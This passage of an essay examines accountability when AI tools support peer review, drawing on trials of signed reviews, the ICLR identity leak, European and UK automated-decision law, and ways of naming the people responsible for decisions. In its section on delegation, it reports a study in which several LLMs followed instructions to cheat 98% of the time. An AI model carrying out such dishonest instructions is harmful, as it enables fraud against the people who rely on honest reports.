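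In a pilot at five journals where signing was optional, about 8.1% of reviewers let the journal publish their names (*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, 2019). Their recommendations were noticeably more positive than those of other reviewers, probably because people are more willing to sign praise. In the *Survey on open peer review* (2017), 67% of respondents expected that requiring names would make people less likely to review for a journal. Still, 44% thought that naming reviewers would improve reviews, while 35% disagreed.

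Losing reluctant reviewers may not do much harm. At the psychiatry journal, people who refused to take part in the trial wrote reviews that averaged only 2.78 out of 5, well below the unsigned reviews of those who took part. But if people who are willing to sign are already careful, the trials had little room to show an improvement. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans raise this possibility themselves. A rule that made everyone sign could have a larger effect on the people who stayed, but could also drive more people away.

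In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), Boudreau found a similar pattern across 52 published experiments on peer review. Interventions often changed how people behaved, such as whether they agreed to review, but had much less effect on their verdicts. In one experiment, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor told some referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* that the journal would publish how long they took. Those referees returned their reports slightly sooner, and the effect was larger among tenured professors. This fits the flight simulator experiment, since people improved at what others would see.

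### What happened when names leaked

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that runs its reviewing, let people look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference's papers, and was circulating them. By the next morning, a commenter had publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers.

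ICLR received reports of authors and reviewers trying to collude, and found that outsiders had harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe several reviewers. Some reviewers felt under pressure to change their scores. People might have been using the bug since 11 November, so the organisers couldn't tell which changes to reviews were honest, and they reset the scores. They also changed the area chairs so that nobody would know whom to contact. They banned members of the ICLR community who had taken part, and rejected those members' papers. In its retrospective, however, ICLR attributed many of the cases to people outside the community.

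The leak shows that some people will use reviewers' names to threaten or bribe them. Advocates of signed reviews should take that seriously, especially in a field where one acceptance can matter a lot to a career. But the leak is weak evidence about what would happen if a conference planned to name its reviewers.

ICLR's reviewers had written their reviews expecting to stay anonymous. When reviewers know in advance that they will be named, those who fear retaliation can decline to review or choose their words differently. The names also came out while reviewers could still change their scores, which is when a threat or bribe is most useful. A journal can avoid this by naming reviewers only when it tells authors the decision, as the *BMJ* planned to do in its first trial.

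We also can't work out how common the abuse was, because ICLR did not publish a count of the cases and there was no similar conference without a leak to compare it with. We can't learn anything from the leak about how carefully reviewers judged, because they had finished their initial reviews before anyone could have used the bug.

The *BMJ* had much less trouble. It sent reviewers and authors a yellow card for confidentially reporting any harm caused by open review, and received one report in nearly five years. Some people may not have bothered to report harm, and van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans point out that general medicine has so many potential reviewers that authors and reviewers are less likely to be rivals. Small specialties could have an experience closer to ICLR's. Even letting reviewers see each other's names carries some risk. In Rastogi and colleagues' survey, about 7% of respondents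 reported experiencing dishonest behaviour as a result, at UAI or elsewhere.

### Who gets blamed for following or overriding AI

People who sign a decision may also think about how it would look if it went wrong. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI system gave the doctor treatment advice. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

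In a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if it had missed it too. People don't necessarily blame an AI tool that was involved, though. In a 2020 study of cars that a person and a computer drive together, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes.

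These participants were judging invented cases outside their own fields, and researchers whose own paper had been rejected might be less forgiving. Still, the results suggest that an editor who overrules an AI tool and turns out to be wrong may look worse than one who went along with it, which gives a named editor a reason to defer. That reason is strongest for objections that need expert judgement, where agreeing with the AI is easy to defend. For the missing control, by contrast, an editor who had opened the supplement would have had a far better defence than one who had followed the summary. Making a named editor a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for the AI's mistakes, could therefore make some decisions worse, even if it encourages people to check simple facts.

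### Whether delegation weakens the sense of duty

The case for naming someone also assumes that people still feel responsible for work they have handed to an AI tool. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants privately watched ten die rolls and were paid one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it.

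When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they gave the machine an explicit rule for each number, and about 50% when they chose the data that would train it. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", honesty fell to about 15%. In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

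Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can benefit from a lie without spelling it out. A reviewer who asks an LLM for a tough review is in a somewhat similar position. The reviewer hasn't told the LLM to invent a missing experiment, but benefits from a report that looks thorough.

However, reviewers type their instructions in ordinary language, and the results for that kind of delegation were much less alarming. In a third study, participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine, and there was no evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more. But human agents often refused to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Newer models might behave differently, but a person who delegates to software can't rely on it to refuse dishonest instructions.

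Lying for a few cents is also different from failing to open a file. Still, if vagueness weakens people's sense of duty, asking them for specific statements should help. A reviewer who hadn't searched the supplement for the control would have to lie outright to confirm that they had, much like the people who reported each roll themselves.

### Known to the public, the authors or the institution

In all of these trials, the editors could find out who had written each review. The trials therefore measure the effect of also revealing the reviewer's name to authors, other reviewers or the public. They don't measure the effect of being identifiable to the institution, because no trial included a group of reviewers whom the institution couldn't identify.

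The evidence is strongest on naming reviewers to authors, which several medical journals have tested in trials. The evidence on naming them to the public comes mainly from the *BMJ*'s 2010 trial, and the journal posted reviews only for papers it accepted. Public naming on those terms wouldn't have identified the laboratory's reviewer. ICLR already relies on publicity for authors. It reveals who wrote every paper at the end of the process, and in its policies for the 2027 conference it calls this especially valuable in the AI era. However, it has kept its reviewers anonymous and hasn't tested experimentally whether naming makes authors more careful.

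The institution fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions best. A senior editor can be well informed, clearly has the right to ask questions, and need not have a known opinion about the paper. Authors' opinions of their own paper are already known, and most of the public couldn't judge whether an objection was sound. This is a decent argument for having the institution question reviewers in private, but it isn't evidence that doing so works. ICML and ICLR have both threatened reviewers with penalties, but neither assigned the threat at random, so nobody can tell whether the threats made reviews more accurate.

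A better trial would separate the effect of being named from the effect of expecting to be questioned. Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer's name to be disclosed to the journal alone, to the journal and the authors, or to everyone. Separately, they would tell half of the reviewers in each group, before they start reading, that a senior editor will ask them to justify their main objections. Each reviewer would get an AI-written commentary on the paper that includes one objection the paper's supplement disproves. The researchers would record who opened the supplement and who repeated the false objection, and would correct the error before any decision went out. They could run the same trial with editors, whom trials of signed reviews have largely ignored.

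With about 170 reviewers in each of the six groups, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who catch the error. The total, just over 1,000 reviewers, is a lot for one journal but a small fraction of the 17,886 at ICML 2026. The invitations would state the conditions so the researchers could count refusals in each group. But some reviewers should learn their conditions only after accepting, as in the *BMJ*'s 2010 trial, because otherwise a difference in care might reflect only who agreed to take part.

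If reviewers caught more errors when they expected to be questioned about their reviews, regardless of who knew their names, journals could keep them anonymous to authors and still get more careful reviews. If only public naming had this effect, journals would have to decide how many reviewers they were willing to lose and how to protect those who stayed.

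## What the law asks of a human who takes the final decision

A journal can decide for itself whom to name and whom to question. A university that uses AI to choose students or staff has less freedom, because data protection law and the EU's AI Act limit how much it can leave to a machine. Courts and regulators applying data protection law have to work out whether a person who approves an AI tool's output has really made the decision or the approval is a formality. None of their leading cases is about peer review, but an editor's signature raises much the same problem.

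### When a person's approval doesn't count

A 1978 French law barred courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The same idea remains in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

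Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by paying someone to click "approve" on every result. In a 2019 summary of its own and the European guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explained that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. They must weigh it against all the available data and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

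The Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 for breaking Article 22, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority fined the company, not any of its managers. Uber has appealed.

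### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case is closer to peer review, because the company that produced the score did not take the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

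In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated, and its effects were serious because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

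The Court was trying to avoid a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and OQ could not have demanded that it explain the score. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates one. This closely resembles the accountability gaps that worry some philosophers, and the Court closed it by putting duties on the company that had the information. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the agency, and not just the lender, now has to comply with Article 22.

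The Court did not have to decide whether anyone at the lender had thought about OQ's application. One refusal can involve two decisions, the agency's and the lender's. The Court also left open how much reliance is "strong", and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises this question. Following a score almost every time counts as strong reliance, but it is hard to say whether following it two times out of three would.

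According to Rijo, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision when a person affected by the decision asks. If the organisation wants to protect a trade secret, it must take that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

### The British test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has defined a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act lets organisations make many more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but keeps strict limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, get a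 human to intervene, and contest the result.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the regulator has drafted some criteria. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- assess the decision while it is still possible to change it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations
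- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The person should be involved in every decision, so checking a sample is not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did.

These criteria are still a draft. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code that courts must take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

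The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". It doesn't matter whether anyone uses the opportunity. A journal that only requires an editor to approve each AI-supported decision has a rule closer to this test than to the main British one.

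Organisations can also misjudge whether a human is really taking the decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. A funder or publisher that describes its AI in the same way may be making the same mistake.

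### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the organisations that build and use "high-risk" AI systems, rather than basing those duties on whether a person or a machine decided. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and expects overseers to remain aware of it, though awareness may not help much, given how often trained doctors still followed wrong advice.

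The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of these, journals and conferences most often neglect support, by giving people more papers than they have time to check. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the Act sets no maximum caseload. It generally requires two people to check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd.

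None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public university that buys an admissions tool in 2027 might therefore have until 2030.

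The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a separate duty on staff knowledge. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which research decisions are on the list

Annex III of the AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) covers some academic decisions. Point 3 includes AI systems meant to determine admission to educational institutions at all levels. Point 4 includes systems for recruitment and for decisions about promotion or dismissal. These systems are not always high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people.

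Annex III doesn't mention manuscripts, research grants or ethics approval. The nearest entry for grants is in point 5, on tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services". Recital 58 of the Act gives health care, social security and housing assistance as examples, which are very different from research grants. The 2026 amendment did not change Annex III. Its recital 9 gives scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of "other" AI systems, meaning ones that are not high-risk. So a tool doesn't become high-risk just because a public body uses it to score applications.

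The GDPR has no such list, so it could in principle apply more widely. In 2017 the CJEU held in the *Nowak* case that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, and reviews of a researcher's paper might well be too. But it is much less clear that rejecting one paper affects its authors seriously enough.

| Decision | On the AI Act's high-risk list? | Serious enough for Article 22? |
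|---|---|---|
| Admission to a degree | Yes | Very likely |
| Hiring or promotion | Yes | Very likely |
| Personal fellowship | Only if it is also a job or a place to study | Probably |
| Research grant | No | Arguable |
| Manuscript | No | Doubtful |
| Ethics approval of a study | No | Doubtful |

The right-hand column is a judgement, because much of the law depends on context. Under the ICO's draft, organisations should consider effects on employment opportunities and professional standing, which could help a researcher who needs a grant to keep their job.

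CRANE's AI-only rejections of British grant proposals probably came closest to giving applicants a legal right to human intervention. They would have had that right if losing the grant was significant for them and the tool used their personal data.

A manuscript tool is not on the list, but a promotion committee that used its scores to rank candidates would be using AI for a listed purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes a system in this way can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

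### Whose decision it is when a computer makes it

Governments have had to settle who answers for AI-supported decisions on benefits and permits, and their answers differ. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns the duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to someone else the head of the department names. These duties include completing and publishing an impact assessment before the system goes live.

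The directive also avoids the argument about "solely" because, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that only assist with a decision, even when an officer makes the final one. If a federal research agency gave its panels AI scores for grant applications, the directive would probably apply, whereas Article 22 might not.

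Some Australian laws treat a computer's decision as an official's own. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and each one legally counts as the head's decision, even though the head has not considered every claim. The purpose is to give each decision a legal maker, so that claimants can challenge it in the ordinary way.

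In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian case from 2018, a tax official had entered details into a system that generated a letter, which appeared to waive the interest on a taxpayer's debt in return for a lump sum. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later claimed that it had never decided to waive the interest. A federal appeal court agreed by two to one that there had been no decision, because a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and the official had not done so.

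Treating a computer's output as an official's decision prevents this, but it doesn't make the official think about the case. The Canadian approach at least gives the named person the realistic task of checking the system before it handles anyone's application.

### Why the organisation usually answers first

Canada's named official mostly has duties within government. The law firm Osler points out that the department is responsible for complying with the directive. Similarly, under the GDPR, the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data, is responsible for complying and must be able to prove it. The controller is normally an organisation. Under the AI Act, the deployer must choose competent overseers and breaches Article 26 if they are not competent.

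One practical reason is that if the law made only the individual responsible, OQ or an Uber driver would have to find out which employee had approved a result before they could complain. An employee also couldn't pay a fine as large as Uber's. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports a warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously.

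The organisation can assign tasks to named people and discipline those who neglect them, but this doesn't reduce what it owes to outsiders. Personal legal duties are less common, although financial regulators impose them on some senior managers.

Peer review fits this arrangement less well than ordinary employment does. Reviewers are usually unpaid outsiders, and many use their own LLM accounts. If a reviewer uploads a manuscript to an LLM against the journal's rules, the journal can plausibly argue that it was not the one using the AI. That argument would be much harder to make about a summarising tool the journal gave its editors.

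### The missing control and SCHUFA

In the laboratory's case, the AI summary that listed the missing control first could correspond to SCHUFA's score, and the editorial committee to the lender. This is only an analogy, because the CJEU ruled on credit scores, not peer review.

The laboratory would have to show that the committee drew strongly on the summary. The finding in SCHUFA was about what lenders nearly always did, and a single rejection can't show a pattern. The journal's records might show that the committee rejected nearly every paper whose summary began by noting a missing experiment, but a careful committee would also reject most papers that really lacked a crucial experiment. Stronger evidence would be that the members hardly ever opened anything except the summary.

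If the committee split as Ada, Ben and Cara did, the false claim decided the outcome through Cara's vote alone. The CJEU's phrase "determining role" could describe the claim's effect on that vote, but the Court used it of a score that lenders regularly follow.

Another difference is that SCHUFA's score was fully automated, whereas a reviewer tidied up the LLM's objection before submitting it. By the ICO's criteria, that reviewer's involvement was hardly meaningful, because they ignored the supplement. The editor had the authority to recommend acceptance but also ignored the supplement, so their involvement fails the same test. However, the other reviewers may have read the paper carefully, in which case the rejection involved plenty of human judgement. The legal tests apply to decisions, not to individual claims, so a journal could pass them all and still reject a paper for a reason nobody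 had checked.

The Court's worry about explanations fits the case much better. If the laboratory asks why the summary put the missing control first, the committee won't know. The company that runs the tool can reply that it only summarises reviews and decides nothing, but SCHUFA lost with almost the same argument.

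## Ways to put one named person behind a final opinion

To get an explanation, the laboratory needs someone who agreed beforehand to give one. Publishers, regulators and researchers have proposed or adopted several ways to arrange this. These arrangements differ in who learns the person's name, what that person vouches for, how much power and time the person has, which records the person can use, and what happens if the person is wrong.

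### Names printed on the paper

Frontiers publishes each article with the names of its handling editor and the reviewers who endorsed it. Under the publisher's *Principles of peer review*, editors and reviewers judge whether the work is valid, regardless of its likely impact. Handling editors can accept a paper on their own if most reviewers endorse it, but they can only recommend rejection. A chief editor usually decides on rejections, and can also overrule an acceptance.

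At Frontiers, reviewers who recommend rejection or withdraw stay anonymous, so the printed names cover only acceptances. This makes some sense, because Frontiers charges authors a fee only when it accepts a paper, and so has more reason to be careless about accepting than about rejecting. In 2020 its handling editors followed the reviewers' recommendations in nine out of ten cases without asking for further opinions. The editors may well have read those papers carefully and agreed, but readers can't tell that from a printed name.

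Frontiers can remove editors and reviewers who do poor work. If they submit fake reports or belong to a ring that approves papers without proper review, Frontiers bars them from peer review, rejects any papers they have under consideration and informs their institutions. Its rules set no penalty for an honest mistake.

Other journals name fewer or more people. One journal on Frontiers' platform prints the handling editor's name but never the reviewers', according to its *Review Guidelines*. Under the open model in Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, reviewers sign their reports. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reports beside the article.

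The best evidence that printed names are useful comes from a study of fraud. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, analysed 276,956 articles in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the handling editor on each article. They flagged 45 of its 18,329 editors, either for accepting suspiciously many papers that the journal later retracted or readers criticised online, or for having other flagged editors handle their own papers. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers chose the editors partly for their retractions, but bad luck probably doesn't explain a share this large. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. The study didn't name the editors, but reporters at *Nature* later identified five of them from public data,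 according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

Printing editors' names let outsiders find patterns that the journal had missed. These editors knew their names would appear on the papers they accepted, and that evidently didn't deter them. Nobody could do the same analysis for rejections.

### Declarations by the reviewer

A reviewer can also sign a statement that only the journal sees. Frontiers offers its reviewers an in-house AI assistant, and its *AIRA Review Guide* requires those who use it to declare this in the review form. They must still read the whole manuscript, check the assistant's output and write the review in their own words. The handling editor then evaluates the review. Vicario wants journals to state in their reviewer agreements that reviewers are fully responsible for their reports. Springer Nature's August 2026 rules (*Springer Nature Journal Policies*, 2026) sort AI uses by risk and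 apply the same scheme to authors, reviewers and editors.

These declarations are mostly about the tool. The laboratory's reviewer could have truthfully declared using an LLM and still told the editor that the control was missing.

Poon argues in *Beyond disclosure* that almost nobody can check a reviewer's declaration because almost nobody sees the report. Poon points out that *Nature Communications* has published reviewers' reports for all its papers since 2022, *eLife* since 2023 and *Nature* since 2025, and suggests connecting those reports to AI disclosure. Poon works for XSci, a preprint platform that offers AI reviews, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The suggestion is still good for published papers because readers could test a reviewer's claims against the article, though they couldn't see what the reviewer had typed into an LLM.

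### Checkpoints for the judgements that matter

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Hengzhi Ye proposes that institutions pick out the few judgements that a person has to own. In peer review these could be whether the work is new, what its weaknesses are, and the final recommendation. At each "judgment ownership checkpoint", somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for any corrections, but wouldn't have to record every prompt.

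This is much closer to what the laboratory needs, because it concerns the objection itself. But Ye doesn't say who would ask the questions, how much time the person would have or what would happen if they couldn't answer, and nobody has tested the idea. Even with those details settled, the laboratory's reviewer could explain why a missing control would be serious, sincerely endorse the objection and accept responsibility for it without having opened the supplement. A checkpoint for factual claims therefore also needs to cover where the reviewer looked.

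Frontiers uses the word "checkpoint" differently. Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning full publishing lifecycle* describes "permission-to-proceed" checks that people go through when they use AI, on things like what they may enter and how they will verify the output. People who can't meet the conditions should use AI only for low-impact tasks or not at all. These checks could have stopped the reviewer from using the LLM as they did, but they don't require anyone to vouch for the finished judgement.

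### Logs of what the AI contributed

The EUI Library's guide recommends detailed logs of reviewers' prompts, the AI's outputs and the changes people made afterwards, along with the model, its version and settings, and the datasets behind it. The logs are meant to show which parts of a review came from the person and which from the software. The guide warns that the person who signs a review may keep the formal responsibility while some of the real responsibility moves to the software. Frontiers' guidance includes templates for such logs.

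A log would be very useful in the laboratory's case. It would show that the reviewer uploaded only the main text, which explains the mistake, and that the editor's tool then moved the objection to the top. It wouldn't show whether the reviewer owned the objection in Ye's sense, but the laboratory mainly wants to know where the false claim came from.

### A chair who signs for the committee

When a committee decides, one person can sign its reasons without implying that every member agreed with them. For decades, the president of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, has signed each of its judgments. A judgment must state the reasons and name the judges in the majority, and any judge who disagrees may attach a separate opinion. In 2011 the president, Hisashi Owada, signed a judgment that dismissed Georgia's case against Russia and also published a dissent from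 it. His signature meant that the reasons were the court's, even though he had voted the other way.

The nearest equivalent in research is an ethics board whose chair signs the letter and whose minutes record the vote. A journal could also have the chair record how many members accepted each reason. If the laboratory's committee split as Ada, Ben and Cara did, the record would show that one member doubted the method because of the missing control, another thought the result unimportant, and neither reason had a majority. The authors wouldn't need to know which member held which view. The chair would need authority to send the reasons back if the members couldn't agree on what they had decided.

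### A route for appeal

Frontiers lets authors dispute a rejection through arbitration. The editorial office looks at the case first, may consult the editor and reviewers, and can bring in independent experts. If it sides with the authors, it can return the manuscript to the stage where it was rejected or restart the review with a new editor and new reviewers. Authors can expect the process to take a few weeks to several months, with an update every two to four weeks.

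This gives the authors a real remedy, but they can't hold a particular person to it because the rules name an office. Frontiers does better earlier in the process. An editor who wants to recommend rejection after the first reports must show those reports to the authors and give them one chance to reply. The laboratory could have sent the page number at that point.

### What British banks do

Finance has the most developed scheme for naming the people responsible for decisions. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, starting with banks in 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that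 supervises banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

Regulators must approve each senior manager, who may be a chief executive, a head of operations or the chair of the board or one of its main committees. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the two documents the scheme relies on. A Statement of Responsibilities lists what each manager answers for, and a map shows how the firm's responsibilities fit together. Managers must take reasonable steps to carry out their duties. If something fails, the regulator can punish a manager only if it shows that the manager did not take those steps.

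The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how a named person can be held responsible for a technology failure. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready.

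The regime already covers AI. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that the managers in charge of operations and risk are responsible for AI systems, and that other managers answer for AI in their own areas. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, doubts that a manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to the head of IT. In November 2026, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* reported a reminder that firms and their senior managers keep their obligations when AI agents act for them.

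What counts as a reasonable step is much less clear. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), firms have struggled to apply the existing rules to new uses of AI. The FCA responded in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. But in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle says the examples do little to clarify what regulators expect.

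In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour, and about 95% of firms agreed. However, the PRA was evaluating its own scheme by asking people it supervises. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, notes that the survey covered less than 10% of the institutions concerned. Mondaq reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers and found more caution about risk, but less evidence of change among other staff. Neither survey compared these banks with similar banks outside the regime, and banks had many other reasons to be careful after 2008.

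Sanctions have also been rare, which surprised lawyers who spoke to Jones, a Reuters reporter. Their rarity could mean that managers behave better or that regulators find it hard to prove a case. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed making the regime less burdensome without weakening its overall effect, so the government apparently still thinks the basic idea is worth keeping.

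Senior managers are well paid and have staff and budgets, whereas most reviewers and many editors are volunteers without staff or budgets, so the regime is a better model for a publisher's directors or a conference's program chairs than for reviewers. The Statement of Responsibilities is easy to adopt at any level, though, because it only requires writing down who answers for what.

| Mechanism | Who is named, and to whom | What they vouch for | Power and time | Record | If they are wrong |
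|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed names (Frontiers) | Endorsing reviewers and handling editor, to the public | The accepted paper is valid | Editor can accept; reviewers have ten days to report | The article | Possible retraction; removal for misconduct |
| Reviewer's declaration | Reviewer, to the journal | How they used AI | Can change the review; deadline varies | Review form | Depends on the journal |
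| Ownership checkpoints (Ye) | Reviewer or editor, to the institution | They understand and endorse the judgement | Not specified | Their explanation | They must see to the correction |
| Chair's signature | Chair, to the authors | The committee's reasons and votes | Can send reasons back; time varies | Minutes | Committee votes again |
| AI log | User of the tool, to the journal | Nothing by itself | None | Prompts, outputs and edits | Helps to trace the error |
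| Appeal (Frontiers) | An office, to the authors | Whether the rejection stands | Can reopen the case; weeks to months | Reviews and the authors' reply | Not specified |
| Senior managers regime | Manager, to regulators and on a public register | Reasonable steps in their own area | Staff, budget and a full-time job | Statement of Responsibilities | Fine or ban |

### A complete scheme for the missing control

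No single one of these mechanisms would be enough for the laboratory, but a journal could combine them so that three people each vouch for what they control.

The reviewer certifies any objection serious enough to justify rejecting the paper, and states what they checked. If the objection is that an experiment is missing, the reviewer confirms that they searched the manuscript and every supplementary file and did not find it. The journal knows the reviewer's name, but the authors don't. A reviewer who hasn't had time to look can mark the objection as unchecked without penalty.

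The editor certifies the decision and its reasons by signing the letter to the authors, listing the reasons that decided the outcome, and stating how they checked each one. If a committee votes, its chair supplies the reasons and says how many members supported each. The editor can't overrule the committee but can suspend a rejection and require a new vote, because otherwise the named person couldn't correct a mistake.

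A journal can have a senior person, perhaps its publishing director, sign a public statement on how it tested its summarising tool, what mistakes the tool tends to make and how many papers each editor handles. The same person answers for the final opinion if the editor had no realistic chance to check the tool's output.

The false claim then has to get past several people, and what happens depends on where it stops.

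| When the error comes to light | Who discovers it | Who explains it | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review goes in | Reviewer | Nobody needs to | Reviewer deletes the objection |
| Before the recommendation | Editor | Reviewer, to the editor | Editor corrects the summary |
| Before the committee votes | Laboratory, replying to the reviews | Editor, to the laboratory | Editor withdraws the recommendation |
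| After the rejection | Laboratory, reading the letter | Editor, to the laboratory | Committee votes again |

With luck, the reviewer reaches the question about the supplement, opens the file, finds the control and corrects the error. If the reviewer signs without looking, the editor is supposed to check the decisive objection. If the editor misses the error too, the laboratory will almost certainly be the one to notice, because it knows it ran the experiment. The journal should therefore show the laboratory the reviews before the committee votes, as Frontiers does before it rejects a paper.

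Suppose all of this fails and the laboratory learns of the objection from the rejection letter. It writes to the editor with the page number. The editor asks the reviewer what happened, and the reviewer admits giving an LLM only the main text. The editor tells the laboratory this, without naming the reviewer, and also admits trusting the summary. The editor sees from the chair's record that Cara's vote depended on the control, so the committee votes again and accepts the paper by two to one.

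The publishing director then has the journal search its other files for summaries that open with an unchecked claim that an experiment is missing. If the editor had 40 papers that week, the director also has to explain that workload.

The reviewer deserves most of the blame because they signed a false statement about a file they never opened. But the editor is responsible for giving the laboratory an explanation and a new vote, even if the reviewer doesn't answer the editor's questions. An objection should stop counting if nobody will defend it.

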